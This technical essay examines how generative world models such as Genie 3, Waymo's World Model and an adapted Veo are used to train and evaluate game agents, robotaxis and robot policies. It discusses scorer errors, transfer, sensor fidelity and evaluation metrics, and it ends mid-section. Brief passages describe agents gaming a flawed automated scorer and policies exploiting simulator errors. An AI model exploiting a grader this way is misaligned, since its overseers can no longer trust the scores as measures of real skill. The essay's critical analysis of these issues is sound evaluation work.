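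The SIMA Team traces the idea to a proposal Jeff Clune made in 2019, before Genie existed. Clune, who later worked on SIMA 2, suggested that an agent could keep learning indefinitely if it could search through every possible type of environment, and that a neural network that predicts the next state from any action could supply those environments. The team calls its Genie 3 experiment the first preliminary working example of an agent learning inside such a model.

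The Genie 3 experiment was preliminary. The team describes generating attempts, scoring them and training on them, but seems to have chosen the tasks and worlds in advance. An unlimited curriculum would need a way to keep generating worlds at the right level of difficulty, which the experiment didn't test.

The actions available to the agent also limit the curriculum. Genie 3 can generate as many worlds as anyone wants to pay for, but if the agent can only walk and look around, more worlds only give it more places to practise doing so.

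### Errors by the scorer

In the research environments, a program can check an object's position to see whether the agent lifted it. In commercial games, the SIMA Team used programs that read messages on the screen, and where that wouldn't work, five people rated each video. A Genie world has no object positions to check and few reliable on-screen messages, so the Gemini scorer has to score the agent from the images alone.

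Even a fairly accurate scorer can let through many wrong training examples, especially on the hard tasks where the agent most needs practice. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10 out of 100 attempts, and the scorer passes 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures. It will then pass 9 successes and 9 failures. If the next version learns mainly from the attempts that passed, half of those examples will be wrong. If the agent succeeded in 60 out of 100 attempts, the same scorer would pass 54 successes and only 4 failures.

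Random scoring errors may partly cancel out over many attempts, but consistent ones are worse. If the scorer tends to accept any round red object as a mushroom, the agent can learn to stop in front of red balls. Testing in new worlds doesn't rule this problem out, because the same Gemini-based scorer marks both the natural and the urban worlds, so the agent's scores would improve in both.

DeepMind's SIMA Team adjusted the scorer's rubric until its scores agreed with human preferences between pairs of attempts, but only on a small set. The *ASKA* shelter is stronger evidence, because the game's rules determine whether a player has built one. The team reports no similar check for the Genie 3 worlds. It could add one fairly cheaply by having five people rate a sample of videos from those worlds, as it did for the games.

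A scorer based on human preferences might also miss the most valuable kind of success. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) reports that Jack Parker-Holder hopes for a "Move 37 moment" for embodied agents. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 in its 2016 match against Lee Sae Dol, and professional commentators at first took it for a mistake (Moufarek and Bolton, *From Atari to EVE Online*, 2026). AlphaGo could learn such moves because the rules of Go determined who had won, whereas a scorer that penalises apparently unnecessary actions might have marked Move 37 down.

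### Short sessions and few things to do

A Genie 3 world lasts a few minutes. That is long enough for the agent to find a mushroom but not to build a shelter, which took it up to an hour in *ASKA*. Parker-Holder and Fruchter acknowledge the limit but argue that Genie 3 stays consistent long enough for agents to carry out longer sequences of actions and pursue more complex goals than before.

SIMA 2 also has a short memory because it has to respond quickly, and it struggles with very long tasks, according to Google DeepMind. The SIMA Team tried pairing it with Gemini Pro, which periodically reviews the recent video, writes itself a summary and gives SIMA 2 its next instruction. This helps the agent keep track of what it was doing, but it doesn't extend Genie 3's own memory of the world, such as where the agent left an axe.

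In October 2026, another DeepMind experiment showed how far agents can get in a world whose state persists. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave four agents the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. The team succeeded after 2,783 programs, 605 deaths, and 27 hours and 14 minutes, which is more than 500 times as long as a three-minute Genie session. The agents controlled their players by writing code for Mineflayer, a library for *Minecraft* bots, instead of pressing keys. Genie has no such library because it doesn't store blocks or inventories that a program could look up.

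DeepMind also plans to use a conventional game for research on long tasks. Moufarek and Bolton still present SIMA 2 as the company's general game-playing agent, but the research programme they describe begins with an offline copy of *EVE Online*, a space game with a persistent economy. They want to study memory, continual learning and plans that run for weeks or longer. A world that lasts only a few minutes would be of little use for this.

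The other restriction is that an agent can't do much in a Genie 3 world. In *ASKA* the agent gathered berries, used menus and slept in a shelter, whereas in Genie 3 it mostly navigated to objects. A typed event can make a door open, but the agent doesn't open it itself. Google DeepMind adds that precise keyboard and mouse control remains difficult for SIMA 2. For robotics, the practice so far is relevant to crossing a room but hardly to picking anything up.

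### Whether the skill carries over

In the published results, skills carry over from games to Genie 3 worlds, and from urban Genie 3 worlds to natural ones. The transfer that matters for robotics is from Genie worlds to environments outside Genie, and the SIMA Team reports no test of that.

Some of the improvement may well be specific to Genie 3. SIMA 2 had never trained there before, so practice could have taught it how far the view turns for a given mouse movement, or how long to hold a key to cross a street. Knowing this would help in every Genie 3 world, including the natural ones, but might be useless or slightly harmful anywhere else. The agent may also have learned general skills, such as looking around before setting off, but the two kinds of learning would produce similar scores.

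DeepMind argues that SIMA 2 is relevant to robotics because navigation, tool use and cooperation are building blocks for physical robots. The SIMA Team suggests that an agent might one day control a real robot through a keyboard and mouse. This could work for a wheeled robot, which needs only a few driving commands, but would be awkward for a robotic hand. Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result and was open-minded about its use in robotics, according to *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. He also said that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games."

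Practice in generated environments can help real robots, at least when the environments have proper physics. *EmbodiedGen V2* (2026), which presents a system that generates 3D scenes for robot training, cites a study in which such practice raised success from 9.7% to 79.8% in simulation and from 21.7% to 75.0% on real robots. But these scenes have fixed dimensions, physical properties and objects that stay where they are. The result supports DeepMind's argument that generating many varied worlds is worthwhile, but it doesn't show that worlds made only of video frames would work as well. Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap), does learn inside a video-like world model, but the model is for *Minecraft*.

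DeepMind could test whether SIMA 2's practice carries over without using a robot. It already has the original agent's results on navigation tasks in *ASKA*, such as "Go near the raw food silo". It could have the agent practise only in Genie 3 and then run the same tasks again, with human raters instead of the Gemini scorer. If the agent improved, it would have learned something in Genie 3 that is useful outside it.

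## Waymo: adapting Genie 3 to a driverless car's sensors and controls

SIMA 2 could use an unmodified Genie 3, but a driverless car has different sensors and sends different commands. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, therefore adapted Genie 3 to its cars. The resulting Waymo World Model, introduced in February 2026, generates what a car's cameras and lidar would record during a drive (Waymo, 2026). Lidar measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. The policy is the Waymo Driver, the software that also drives the real cars.

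Waymo described the model in a blog post with videos, but apparently not in a technical paper. *Apollo World* (2026), Baidu's report on a similar simulator it built for its own robotaxis, cites only the post for Waymo's model. *Apollo World* and *HelloWorld* (2026), which presents another driving model, describe the steps involved in more detail, though Waymo may do some of them differently.

### From video to lidar

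Genie 3 first learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo argues that this gives the model an advantage over driving simulators that learn only from a company's own road recordings, which contain only what its cars have encountered. Waymo then trained the model further to produce lidar readings for Waymo's hardware as well as video. The company hasn't said how much data this took or how the network changed.

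A lidar reading may seem very different from a video frame, but software can store it as an image. *Apollo World* does this when it renders lidar from reconstructed streets. Each row of the image stands for a vertical angle, each column for a horizontal angle, and the value in each cell is a distance. For a point x metres ahead of the sensor, y metres to the left and z metres up, the formulas are:

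distance r = √(x² + y² + z²), horizontal angle = atan2(y, x), vertical angle = arcsin(z/r)

If a pedestrian's knee is 20 metres ahead, 2 metres to the left and 1.5 metres below the sensor, the cell at 5.7 degrees left and 4.3 degrees down should contain a distance of 20.2 metres.

The camera images have to agree with this. If they show the pedestrian at 23 metres, the Driver receives conflicting data that a real street wouldn't produce. *Apollo World* generates both kinds of data from the same layout of roads and road users. Its network also shares information between sensors with overlapping views and labels each piece of data with the direction the sensor was facing.

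*HelloWorld* next adapts the model to frames it has generated itself, since it will have little else to continue from in a long run. It then compresses the model so that each frame takes fewer computing steps. Waymo also has a more efficient variant for long scenes.

Waymo's cars also carry radar. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026) says radar can detect objects through heavy rain, fog and dust. The February announcement mentions only camera and lidar output. If the World Model doesn't generate radar data, either other software has to supply it or the Driver runs without radar in the foggy scenes where it would help most.

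### Pedals, layouts and prompts

Engineers can control the World Model with driving actions, scene layouts and text. The simulation responds to the driving actions, while the layouts determine the roads, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. Text can change the weather or the time of day, or describe an entire scene.

The Waymo World Model avoids the main problem with Genie 4's pipetting demonstration, where the text described the outcome of the robot's action. A prompt can flood a simulated street, but the Waymo Driver still controls whether the car enters the water.

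Waymo hasn't specified what form the driving actions take. In *Apollo World*, the driving software sends steering, throttle and brake commands, and a separate vehicle model calculates where they take the car. Another model moves the surrounding traffic. The generator then produces camera and lidar data for the new positions, so it doesn't have to calculate how far a braking car rolls. Waymo may do something similar. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), published before the World Model, described generating sensor data from a compact, structured description of the scene.

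If software calculates the car's motion separately, a prompt for snow may change only the pictures, and someone would have to lower the grip in the vehicle model to match. A car braking at a constant rate a from speed v stops after a distance of v²/2a. From 15 metres a second, that's about 19 metres on a dry road (a = 6 m/s²) and 56 metres on slippery snow (a = 2 m/s²). Waymo shows a drive across a snowy Golden Gate Bridge but doesn't report whether braking takes longer there.

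### Elephants, floods and a car going the wrong way

Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by February, but they had presumably encountered few elephants. Genie 3 learned roughly what elephants look like from its training videos, and further training taught it how Waymo's lidar records a scene. The World Model combines the two to generate an elephant in both camera and lidar data. Waymo's other examples include a tornado, a lion, a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

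Some simulations of rare events start from a real event instead of a prompt. In one, the Driver evades a vehicle going in the wrong direction, and the scene follows the real event before switching to generated camera and lidar data. Engineers can also place road users in a layout, or convert ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo car would have recorded. Waymo considers converted footage the most realistic option because it starts from a real scene. The lidar readings are still inferred, since a dashcam doesn't measure distance.

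Simulated sensor data is hardest to check for the rarest events. Waymo can compare generated lidar readings of a parked car with a huge number of real ones, but it probably has no real readings of an elephant. That may not matter much, because the Driver should stop for a large solid object even if its outline is half a metre off. Errors are more likely to matter with floodwater. Smooth water can reflect laser pulses away from the sensor, leaving gaps in the data that the Driver may rely on to recognise a flood. Waymo hasn't said how well the model reproduces these gaps.

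### What if the car had braked?

Suppose a Waymo car was travelling at 15 metres a second with another car 20 metres behind it, and an engineer wants to know what would have happened if the Waymo car had braked. She replays the recorded drive up to the moment she chooses, then replaces the recorded action with braking at 6 m/s². Two seconds later, the simulated car is 12 metres behind its recorded position. The recorded images now show the street from the wrong place, so the World Model has to generate new ones.

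The other cars also have to respond to what the Waymo car does, as they do in a closed-loop simulation. If the car behind only repeats its recorded motion, it hits the Waymo car after about 2.6 seconds, although a human driver would probably have braked. Waymo compares this kind of replay to stepping into a video in which the traffic doesn't react to what you do.

Waymo gives the opposite example, asking whether the Driver could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. The answer depends on how the simulated drivers behave, which can't be checked against the recording because the real drivers never faced that situation. *Apollo World* trains its simulated road users partly with heavy penalties for collisions, which could make them more careful than real people. If so, a pushy driving policy would look safer than it is. Baidu's engineers can also sample more aggressive behaviour, but they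 say they still need a reliable way to tell the policy's mistakes from unrealistic reactions by the traffic.

### Why a reconstructed street breaks down

Engineers can also rerun a drive by reconstructing the street in three dimensions. A common method, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as many coloured, partly transparent blobs. Software adjusts the blobs until pictures rendered from the recorded camera positions match the real pictures.

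A single drive shows each object from only a narrow range of angles. A blob at the wrong depth can look right from all of them, and the recording may not show the far side of a parked van. These errors and gaps become visible when the simulated car moves sideways.

*DriveSplat* (2025) measured the effect with FID, a score for how much a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones (lower is better). StreetGS, an established method, scored 38.3 with the camera 1 metre off the recorded path, 61.9 at 2 metres and 149.6 at 5 metres. The best of the five methods tested still scored 149.3 at 5 metres. A lane is roughly 3.5 metres wide, so an ordinary lane change moves the camera far enough to seriously degrade the images.

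A generative model can fill in the missing views, and Waymo claims that the World Model stays realistic even on a completely new route. Other research supports using generative models this way. *ReconDreamer#* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a video model to repair views from shifted positions, then trains the reconstruction on them. With a 6-metre shift on Waymo's public driving data, its FID was 15.1% lower than an earlier version's. *S2D* (2026) reports that a method whose video model had trained on driving scenes handled lane shifts better than a tool for fixing small flaws in images.

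However, FID measures whether images look real, and a realistic image can still be wrong. Where the recording has no view behind the van, a reconstruction may show a smear, which at least lets the engineer see that data is missing. A generative model may show an empty pavement or a child about to step out, and either would be a guess. As a sensible compromise, *Apollo World* builds reconstructions from repeated drives through the same streets and uses them, where available, to guide the generator.

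### What Waymo has published about accuracy

The February announcement contains no accuracy figures, such as how often the Driver makes the same decision in a generated scene as on the real road, or how far generated lidar distances are from measured ones. Waymo says longer simulations are harder to compute and keep stable. Its efficient variant of the model handles longer scenes, which Waymo shows at four times normal speed, but Waymo doesn't give a maximum length.

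It is also unclear how much Waymo uses the World Model. The company reports tens of billions of simulated miles but doesn't say how many involved it. Waymo uses simulation for both training and testing, and a program called the Critic judges how well the Driver drives. Waymo argues that without a good Critic the Driver risks "grading its own homework". But Waymo also says that the same foundation model underlies the Driver, the Critic and the simulator, so they could share some weaknesses. A simulator based on Genie 3 might reduce that risk, because Genie learned from different data.

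Waymo has published more about how simulation in general informs its deployment decisions. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo tests a candidate software release in a set of simulated scenarios and compares the results for collisions and serious injuries with its acceptance criteria. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo rejects relying entirely on either simulation or real driving, and describes closed-course tests that check the simulator's assumptions. *Safe to Deploy* (2025) lists Waymo's twelve readiness criteria and describes the role of internal safety boards in the decision. All three documents predate the World Model, and Waymo hasn't explained how much weight it now gives the model's results.

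The survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) distinguishes evidence that tests can find failures from evidence about how risky a system is in operation. The World Model seems much better suited to finding failures than to measuring risk. If the Driver heads into a generated flood, engineers have found something worth investigating, even if the water looks slightly wrong. To estimate how often real cars would do this, they would need to know how common such floods are and how closely the simulated Driver's behaviour matches that of the real one.

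### Floods and roadworks in 2026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of road in San Antonio (The Next Web, 2026). A letter from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), confirms that Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems. On faster roads, the car might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to recall documents quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026).

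Waymo had shown a simulated flood only two months before the incident, but it was set in a cul-de-sac, while the car in San Antonio was on a road with a 40 mph limit. The recall documents describe a car that detects possible flooding and still drives on, so more realistic simulated water might not have prevented the failure. A simulation could have exposed the failure if engineers had combined a flood with a fast road and the Critic had marked driving slowly into the water as a mistake.

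Roadworks caused longer-lasting problems. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May after cars entered construction zones, and CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some had driven past ramp-closure signs. The company recalled 3,871 vehicles and resumed freeway rides in late July. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closure on US 101, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways starting 11 November, as Darius Popa reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, and Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere.

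None of these reports says whether Waymo had simulated the situations in the World Model, so they can't show that the model failed. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese commentary from July, makes the same point about the recalls. It argues that familiar elements such as speed, traffic and temporary signs can combine in ways that training didn't cover. Still, the incidents are a reason not to treat a gallery of elephants and tornadoes as evidence that a simulator covers the situations that matter, including much more common ones such as a row of traffic cones.

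### What a robot maker would have to repeat

Driving is easier to simulate in a generated world than handling objects, mainly because a car is supposed to avoid touching things. If the simulated car hits a van, the test has usually produced its result, so the model doesn't need to show accurately how the metal bends. A robot arm has to touch things to do its job, so the simulation has to stay accurate after contact. *Like 2021 with LLMs*, heise online's interview with Genie researchers, describes reliably grasping any object as part of a "control problem" that robotics teams have not yet solved.

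Driving companies also have far more recordings than robotics companies. At an assumed average of 20 mph, 200 million miles is about 10 million hours. A hundred robots recording eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need 50 years to collect as much. Adapting Genie may require only a small part of that data, but Waymo hasn't published the amount.

A robot maker that wanted to adapt Genie 4 in the same way would first need Google's help, because prompting the model through the API doesn't retrain it. Waymo had that kind of access and thanks more than twenty DeepMind researchers for discussions and insights. The robot maker would then have to record camera images, joint positions, force readings and motor commands together, including plenty of failed attempts. Retraining on these recordings would have to add the joint-level control and matching camera views that Genie 4 lacks. Text would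 control only details such as the lighting or the clutter on the table.

Force readings would probably be the hardest output to add. Waymo's model had to learn distances, but pictures contain many more clues to distance, such as an object's apparent size, than to force.

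## Gemini Robotics: testing robot policies in a video model

Two months before Waymo presented its simulator, Google DeepMind published a similar one for a two-armed robot, adapted from Google's text-to-video model Veo 2 rather than from Genie. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) used the adapted model to predict how well different policies would perform, and checked the predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The simulator ranked the policies well on familiar tasks but underestimated how often they would succeed.

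The motor policies in DeepMind's Gemini Robotics family are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Each can attempt many tasks in many places, so testing it thoroughly takes a long time. The team notes that meaningful measurements can require hundreds of thousands of real trials, and engineers want new measurements whenever they change the training. A physics engine could run the trials faster, but making its images realistic enough can take months.

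### Giving Veo a robot's controls and cameras

Veo 2 generates video by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing it in steps until a clip remains. It does this on a compressed version of the video to save computation.

The team trained Veo 2 further on a large set of robot recordings covering many tasks and scenes. The adapted model is action-conditioned, meaning that it takes an image of the scene and a sequence of poses commanded by the policy, and generates the frames that should follow. The model has to learn when a real arm wouldn't reach the commanded pose, for example because the table is in the way.

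The robot has four cameras: one overhead, one at the side and one on each wrist. The policy needs several views because a gripper often hides the object it is about to grasp. The team tiled the four images into a single frame and trained Veo to generate the whole frame at once, which helps keep the positions of objects consistent across the views.

The policies plan one second of movement at a time, as 50 actions. When a test starts, the policy receives the four camera images and an instruction, and outputs its first movements. Veo generates the resulting frames, the policy responds to them, and this closed loop continues for eight seconds. DeepMind has not shown Genie 4 taking motor commands as input in a comparable way.

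If Veo received the instruction, the test could be circular in the same way as the captioned checkers game. The team describes the adapted model's inputs as images and poses, but also writes that each run starts from the images "along with the task instruction", which may mean only that the policy received the instruction. Either way, the poses seem to have determined what the robot did. In one run, the instruction was to put a pink brush in a bowl, but the video shows the robot approaching a banana.

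### Eight policies and five tasks

The test robot was ALOHA 2, and all five tasks involved picking things up and putting them somewhere. One task was to put grapes in a compartment of a grey box, and another was to put a brown bar in the top pocket of a lunch bag. The team varied the positions of the objects, the other items on the table and the background. It also varied the instructions by rephrasing them, translating them into Spanish or adding typos such as "brwn bar". This gave 80 combinations of scene and instruction.

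The eight policies were variants of Gemini Robotics On-Device, a model that can run on a single graphics processor. The team compared the policies' results in Veo and on real robots for the same 80 combinations. Human evaluators scored each run as a success or a failure.

The simulated success rates ranked the eight policies accurately and had a strong linear relationship with the real success rates, but they were lower. The team plots the shortfall but doesn't report its average size.

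This is a good result, but the case was favourable because the scenes resembled the training data for both the policies and the simulator, and all eight policies were variants of one model. As the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out, such agreement depends on which policies the researchers test. A simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that gets the robot into new situations or exploits an error in the video. Ranking policies from several companies would have been a harder test.

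### Correlation and rank violations

The team measured the agreement with two numbers. The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely pairs of numbers follow a straight line. If x is a policy's real success rate, y is its simulated one, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all policies, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The value would still be 1 if every success rate in the simulator were half the real one.

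The other number, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), comes from SIMPLER, a set of simulated tests built with physics engines. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) present SIMPLER in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. They tuned the stiffness and damping of the simulated arm until it followed recorded movements closely, put photographs of the real background behind the scene, and copied textures from photographs onto the objects. In about 1,500 runs, simulated performance correlated strongly with real performance.

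Li and colleagues wanted the simulator to rank policies in the same order as real tests, so that engineers could tell whether a change was an improvement. They didn't aim to reproduce real success rates exactly. Pearson's r isn't ideal for this because it penalises a simulator that ranks every policy correctly but compresses the differences at one end of the scale. A little noise can also change it drastically if the policies are all about equally good. Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order, so it treats a swap between two nearly equal policies like a swap between a good one and a bad one.

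MMRV takes the size of the mistake into account. For two policies i and j with real success rates R_i and R_j, the violation V(i, j) is |R_i − R_j| if the simulator puts them in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise. MMRV takes the worst violation for each of the N policies and averages them:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j)

Suppose an engineer tests four policies and gets these results:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Shortfall |
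|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
| B | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| C | 50% | 42% | 8 points |
| D | 30% | 15% | 15 points |

The correlation is about 0.95. The simulation ranks only B and C in the wrong order, and their real success rates differ by 10 points, so MMRV is (0 + 10 + 10 + 0)/4 = 5 points, or 0.05. The simulation understates success by 17 points on average, even though both numbers look excellent.

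The engineer could reasonably use this simulation to drop D and send A for more testing on a real robot. She shouldn't use it to choose between B and C, and she can't use it to decide whether A is good enough for a customer who needs a 75% success rate, since the simulated 55% would wrongly rule it out. Adding 17 points to every score wouldn't fix this, because A would still fall short at 72%, while C would rise to 59%, 9 points too high.

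Even 80 runs each of B and C on a real robot would put them in the wrong order about one time in ten by chance alone. The simulator's mistake with B and C is therefore much less serious than ranking D above A would be.

A simulator that agrees well with real tests on average can still be badly wrong about a single policy. *AutoEval* (2025) reports that a policy called Open-π0 did very poorly at putting an eggplant in a sink in the SIMPLER simulator but did well on a real robot, so an engineer who trusted the simulator would have rejected a good policy. Simulation also isn't the only way to save labour. AutoEval automates testing on real robots, and it reduced the time people spent on evaluation by more than 99%.

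### Changing the scene with an image editor

Next, the Gemini Robotics Team tested the policies in unfamiliar scenes. The team used Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to edit a picture from the overhead camera according to a written description. A separately trained version of Veo 2 then generated matching pictures for the other three cameras. The policy started from these images and received a new instruction if the object had changed.

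The team edited the scenes in four ways, adding a red, green or blue cloth, a soft toy of 3 to 4 inches, a soft toy of 10 to 12 inches, or a new object that the robot had to handle, such as a toy elephant or a blue teacup. To check the predictions, the team recreated the edited scenes as closely as possible with real objects and tested five policies in them.

For the policy that had done best on the familiar scenes, Veo predicted that the soft toys would affect the success rate least, the cloths more and the new objects most. These predictions broadly matched the real tests, with a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06, but the simulated success rates were again lower than the real ones.

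These numbers are less impressive than they look because they are based on only four kinds of change. With four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers, a correlation of 0.86 or higher occurs about 7% of the time. The MMRV could mean, for instance, that the simulator ranked two kinds of change in the wrong order when their real success rates differed by 12 points. Many roboticists would probably have guessed without a simulator that handling a strange object is harder than ignoring a soft toy.

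In comparisons between policies, the predictions correlated strongly with the real results for the cloths and soft toys. All the policies did badly with new objects, so there was little difference between them to predict. This is unfortunate because the ability to add any object is one of the main attractions of editing the scene.

The videos also showed that in many of its failures with new objects, the best policy went to a more familiar object instead, as it did with the banana and the brush. An engineer who sees this knows what kind of training data to collect next, even if the simulated success rate is off by 20 points.

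### Objects that appear from nowhere

The Gemini Robotics Team acknowledges that the simulator still makes errors when simulating contact, particularly with small objects. In one example, a new object appears while the gripper is handling a different one. Errors like this may explain part of the shortfall in success rates, because a failure counts against the policy even if it happened because a simulated grape slid away for no reason.

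The runs also last only eight seconds, which is enough to put a banana in a bowl but not to clear a table. The team says that generating consistent video from several cameras for a minute or more is an unsolved problem, and suggests that research on models like the first Genie could help. Genie 4 can run for about a minute, but DeepMind hasn't shown it generating matching views for a robot's cameras.

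Human scoring is another bottleneck. If each of the eight policies ran once on each of the 80 combinations, the clips would last about 85 minutes in total. Watching 200,000 clips of the same length would take more than 440 hours. The team therefore wants a vision-language model, which takes images and text, to do the scoring.

DeepMind has since released a candidate. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that this planning model can detect spills, slips and misalignments from video. However, it correctly identified which fifth of a task a robot had reached only 57.4% of the time. Judging whether a finished task succeeded is probably easier, but in generated video the judge would also have to notice when an object has appeared from nowhere.

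### Simulators that flatter the robot

Other video simulators can make policies look better than they are. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) trained an action-conditioned model on simulated data and recordings from nine kinds of robot, and used GPT-4o to judge success. They compared its results with those from a conventional simulator. The model preserved the ranking of policies, but it underestimated success for actions like those in its training data and overestimated it for unfamiliar ones. A new policy is likely to produce unfamiliar actions, and it may look better for that reason alone.

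A later version of this work tested policies for real robots. In *WorldGym*, Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues found that success rates in the world model were highly correlated with real ones, with a correlation of 0.78. Like the Veo team, they say that realistic interaction with objects remains difficult. The two projects aren't fully independent, since Sherry Yang worked on both.

Two more recent studies found the same bias toward overrating policies. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports that both of the world models it tested tended to make tasks easier. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the comparison models often showed a completed task after a failed grasp. DreamTrue's own model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulator, not a real robot. Since Veo's scores were too low and the scores in these studies were too high,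 engineers would need a separate correction for each simulator, and perhaps for each type of policy.

Some recent work reports much closer agreement between simulated and real-world results. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* compares the simulated scores of eight general-purpose policies with their results on RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real-world tests. It reports a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970. The Spearman figure is roughly what would result if the two rankings differed by one swap between neighbouring policies. The researchers used 4,188 generated runs, or more than 500 per policy, so luck had little effect on the simulated scores. They also trained the video model under the conditions it would face when continuing from its own frames, which kept long runs stable.

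*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a similar correlation, 0.983, for six policies from the same leaderboard. But this test was easier because the model received the starting image and the full list of actions from a real run. Those actions can reveal the result, since a robot that drops a cup reaches down again instead of carrying it to the shelf. In a closed-loop test, the policy chooses its actions based on the generated video, so an early error in the video could change what the policy does next.

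A simulator's success rates can correlate almost perfectly with real ones even if it gets the failures wrong. Two policies can both fail half the time, one because it drops things and the other because it picks up the wrong object. *PlayWorld* (2026) also includes human labels for the types of failure in real and simulated runs. Its correlation for success rates was lower, at 0.88, but an engineer trying to fix a policy may care more about whether the types of failure match.

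### Searching for dangerous behaviour

The Gemini Robotics Team also used Veo to look for dangerous behaviour, which is hard to test for on a real robot without risking an accident. The team generated pairs of tabletop scenes and instructions, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to filter them. Each scene had to contain a hazard, such as a sharp knife or a full glass, and judging the safe action had to require both the picture and the instruction. In one type of scene, the instruction is to pick up "the bottle" when there are several, at least one of them unsafe. In another, a person is within reach of the robot.

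The team left out obviously dangerous instructions, such as pouring bleach onto an electronic device, because a filter can reject them without running the policy.

In one simulated run, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!", and the robot touched a person's hand as it reached for the block. In another, it closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. The team then set up both scenes with real props, and the robot did the same things.

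These hazards suit a video simulator well because the policy's own movements cause them. Veo only had to show roughly where the arm would go, not how the screen would crack. Hazards that depend on force or heat are much harder to see in video.

The team gives examples of confirmed hazards but doesn't report how often the simulator missed a hazard or invented one. An invented hazard wastes effort, but engineers can discover it by recreating the scene. A hazard the model can't generate is harder to discover, because the simulation gives engineers no reason to look for it.

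Suppose engineers generate 1,000 scenes, and the real robot would do something dangerous in 50 of them. The simulator's videos show the danger in 30 of those scenes and a false danger in 40 others. The engineers recreate these 70 scenes with props and find the 30 real problems. The other 20 dangerous scenes are among the 930 whose videos look fine. If the engineers also recreated 50 of those 930 scenes, chosen at random, they would still have about a one-in-three chance of finding none of the 20.

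A simulator that underestimates success can make a policy look safer than it is. If the generated gripper fails to pick up a knife, the test never shows whether the policy would have carried the knife towards someone. The eight-second limit also hides anything that would have gone wrong later.

The team recommends combining large-scale simulated tests with careful tests on a few real scenes. This seems right, provided that some of the real tests use scenes that looked safe in simulation. If engineers test only the scenes that looked unsafe, they will find false alarms but not the dangers that the simulation missed.

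### Whether Gemini Robotics 2 used these tests

The launch posts and model cards for the Gemini Robotics 2 models, which DeepMind released on 30 July 2026, don't mention testing in Veo or any other video model. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), the model card for the successor to the policies in the Veo study, refers to "several simulation and on-robot benchmarks" without specifying the kind of simulation. This is only weak evidence that DeepMind didn't use Veo, since launch documents rarely list every internal test. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced another DeepMind motor model on 10 November.

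On-Device 2 improved so much on its predecessor that even a rough simulator might have shown the difference. Its success rate was 75.6% on a robot called Dexmate, compared with 33.3% for the older model, and 53.3% on another robot, the SO101, compared with 6.7%. But these robots were new to the policies, and the Veo simulator would probably also have needed recordings of them to generate their movements correctly.

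Hansen and Xu describe tests of the planning model, ER 2, with a motor policy on a real robot, with a motor policy in simulation, and with a person controlling the robot remotely. Using a person helps separate the planner's mistakes from the motor policy's, because if the task fails even with a skilled operator, the plan was probably at fault.

The new safety benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, also focuses on the planner. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests whether an AI agent refuses tasks that break a robot's operating limits, stops the robot when a person comes too close, and asks for help when an instruction is ambiguous. The Veo tests instead examined the motor policy, so they could show that it would close a laptop on a pair of scissors, but not whether a planner would have intervened.

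The On-Device 2 card recommends pairing the motor policy with a planner for safety decisions and with separate controllers that prevent collisions and control force. If the motor policy makes a dangerous movement when tested alone, the complete robot therefore might not. To find out, engineers would have to run all these parts together in the simulator, but the force controller would need contact readings that a video doesn't contain.

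## DreamGen: training robots on generated video

Video that tends to show success is poor for testing robots but may be good for training them. Robots can learn by imitating demonstrations, which are recordings of a task done properly, together with the motor commands used. People usually record demonstrations by controlling the robot remotely (teleoperation), and each new task requires more recording. *DreamGen* (Jang, Ye et al., 2025) replaced much of this work with a video model. The method, developed mainly at NVIDIA, doesn't need real-time interaction because the robot never acts inside the generated scene.

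### From a photograph to a demonstration

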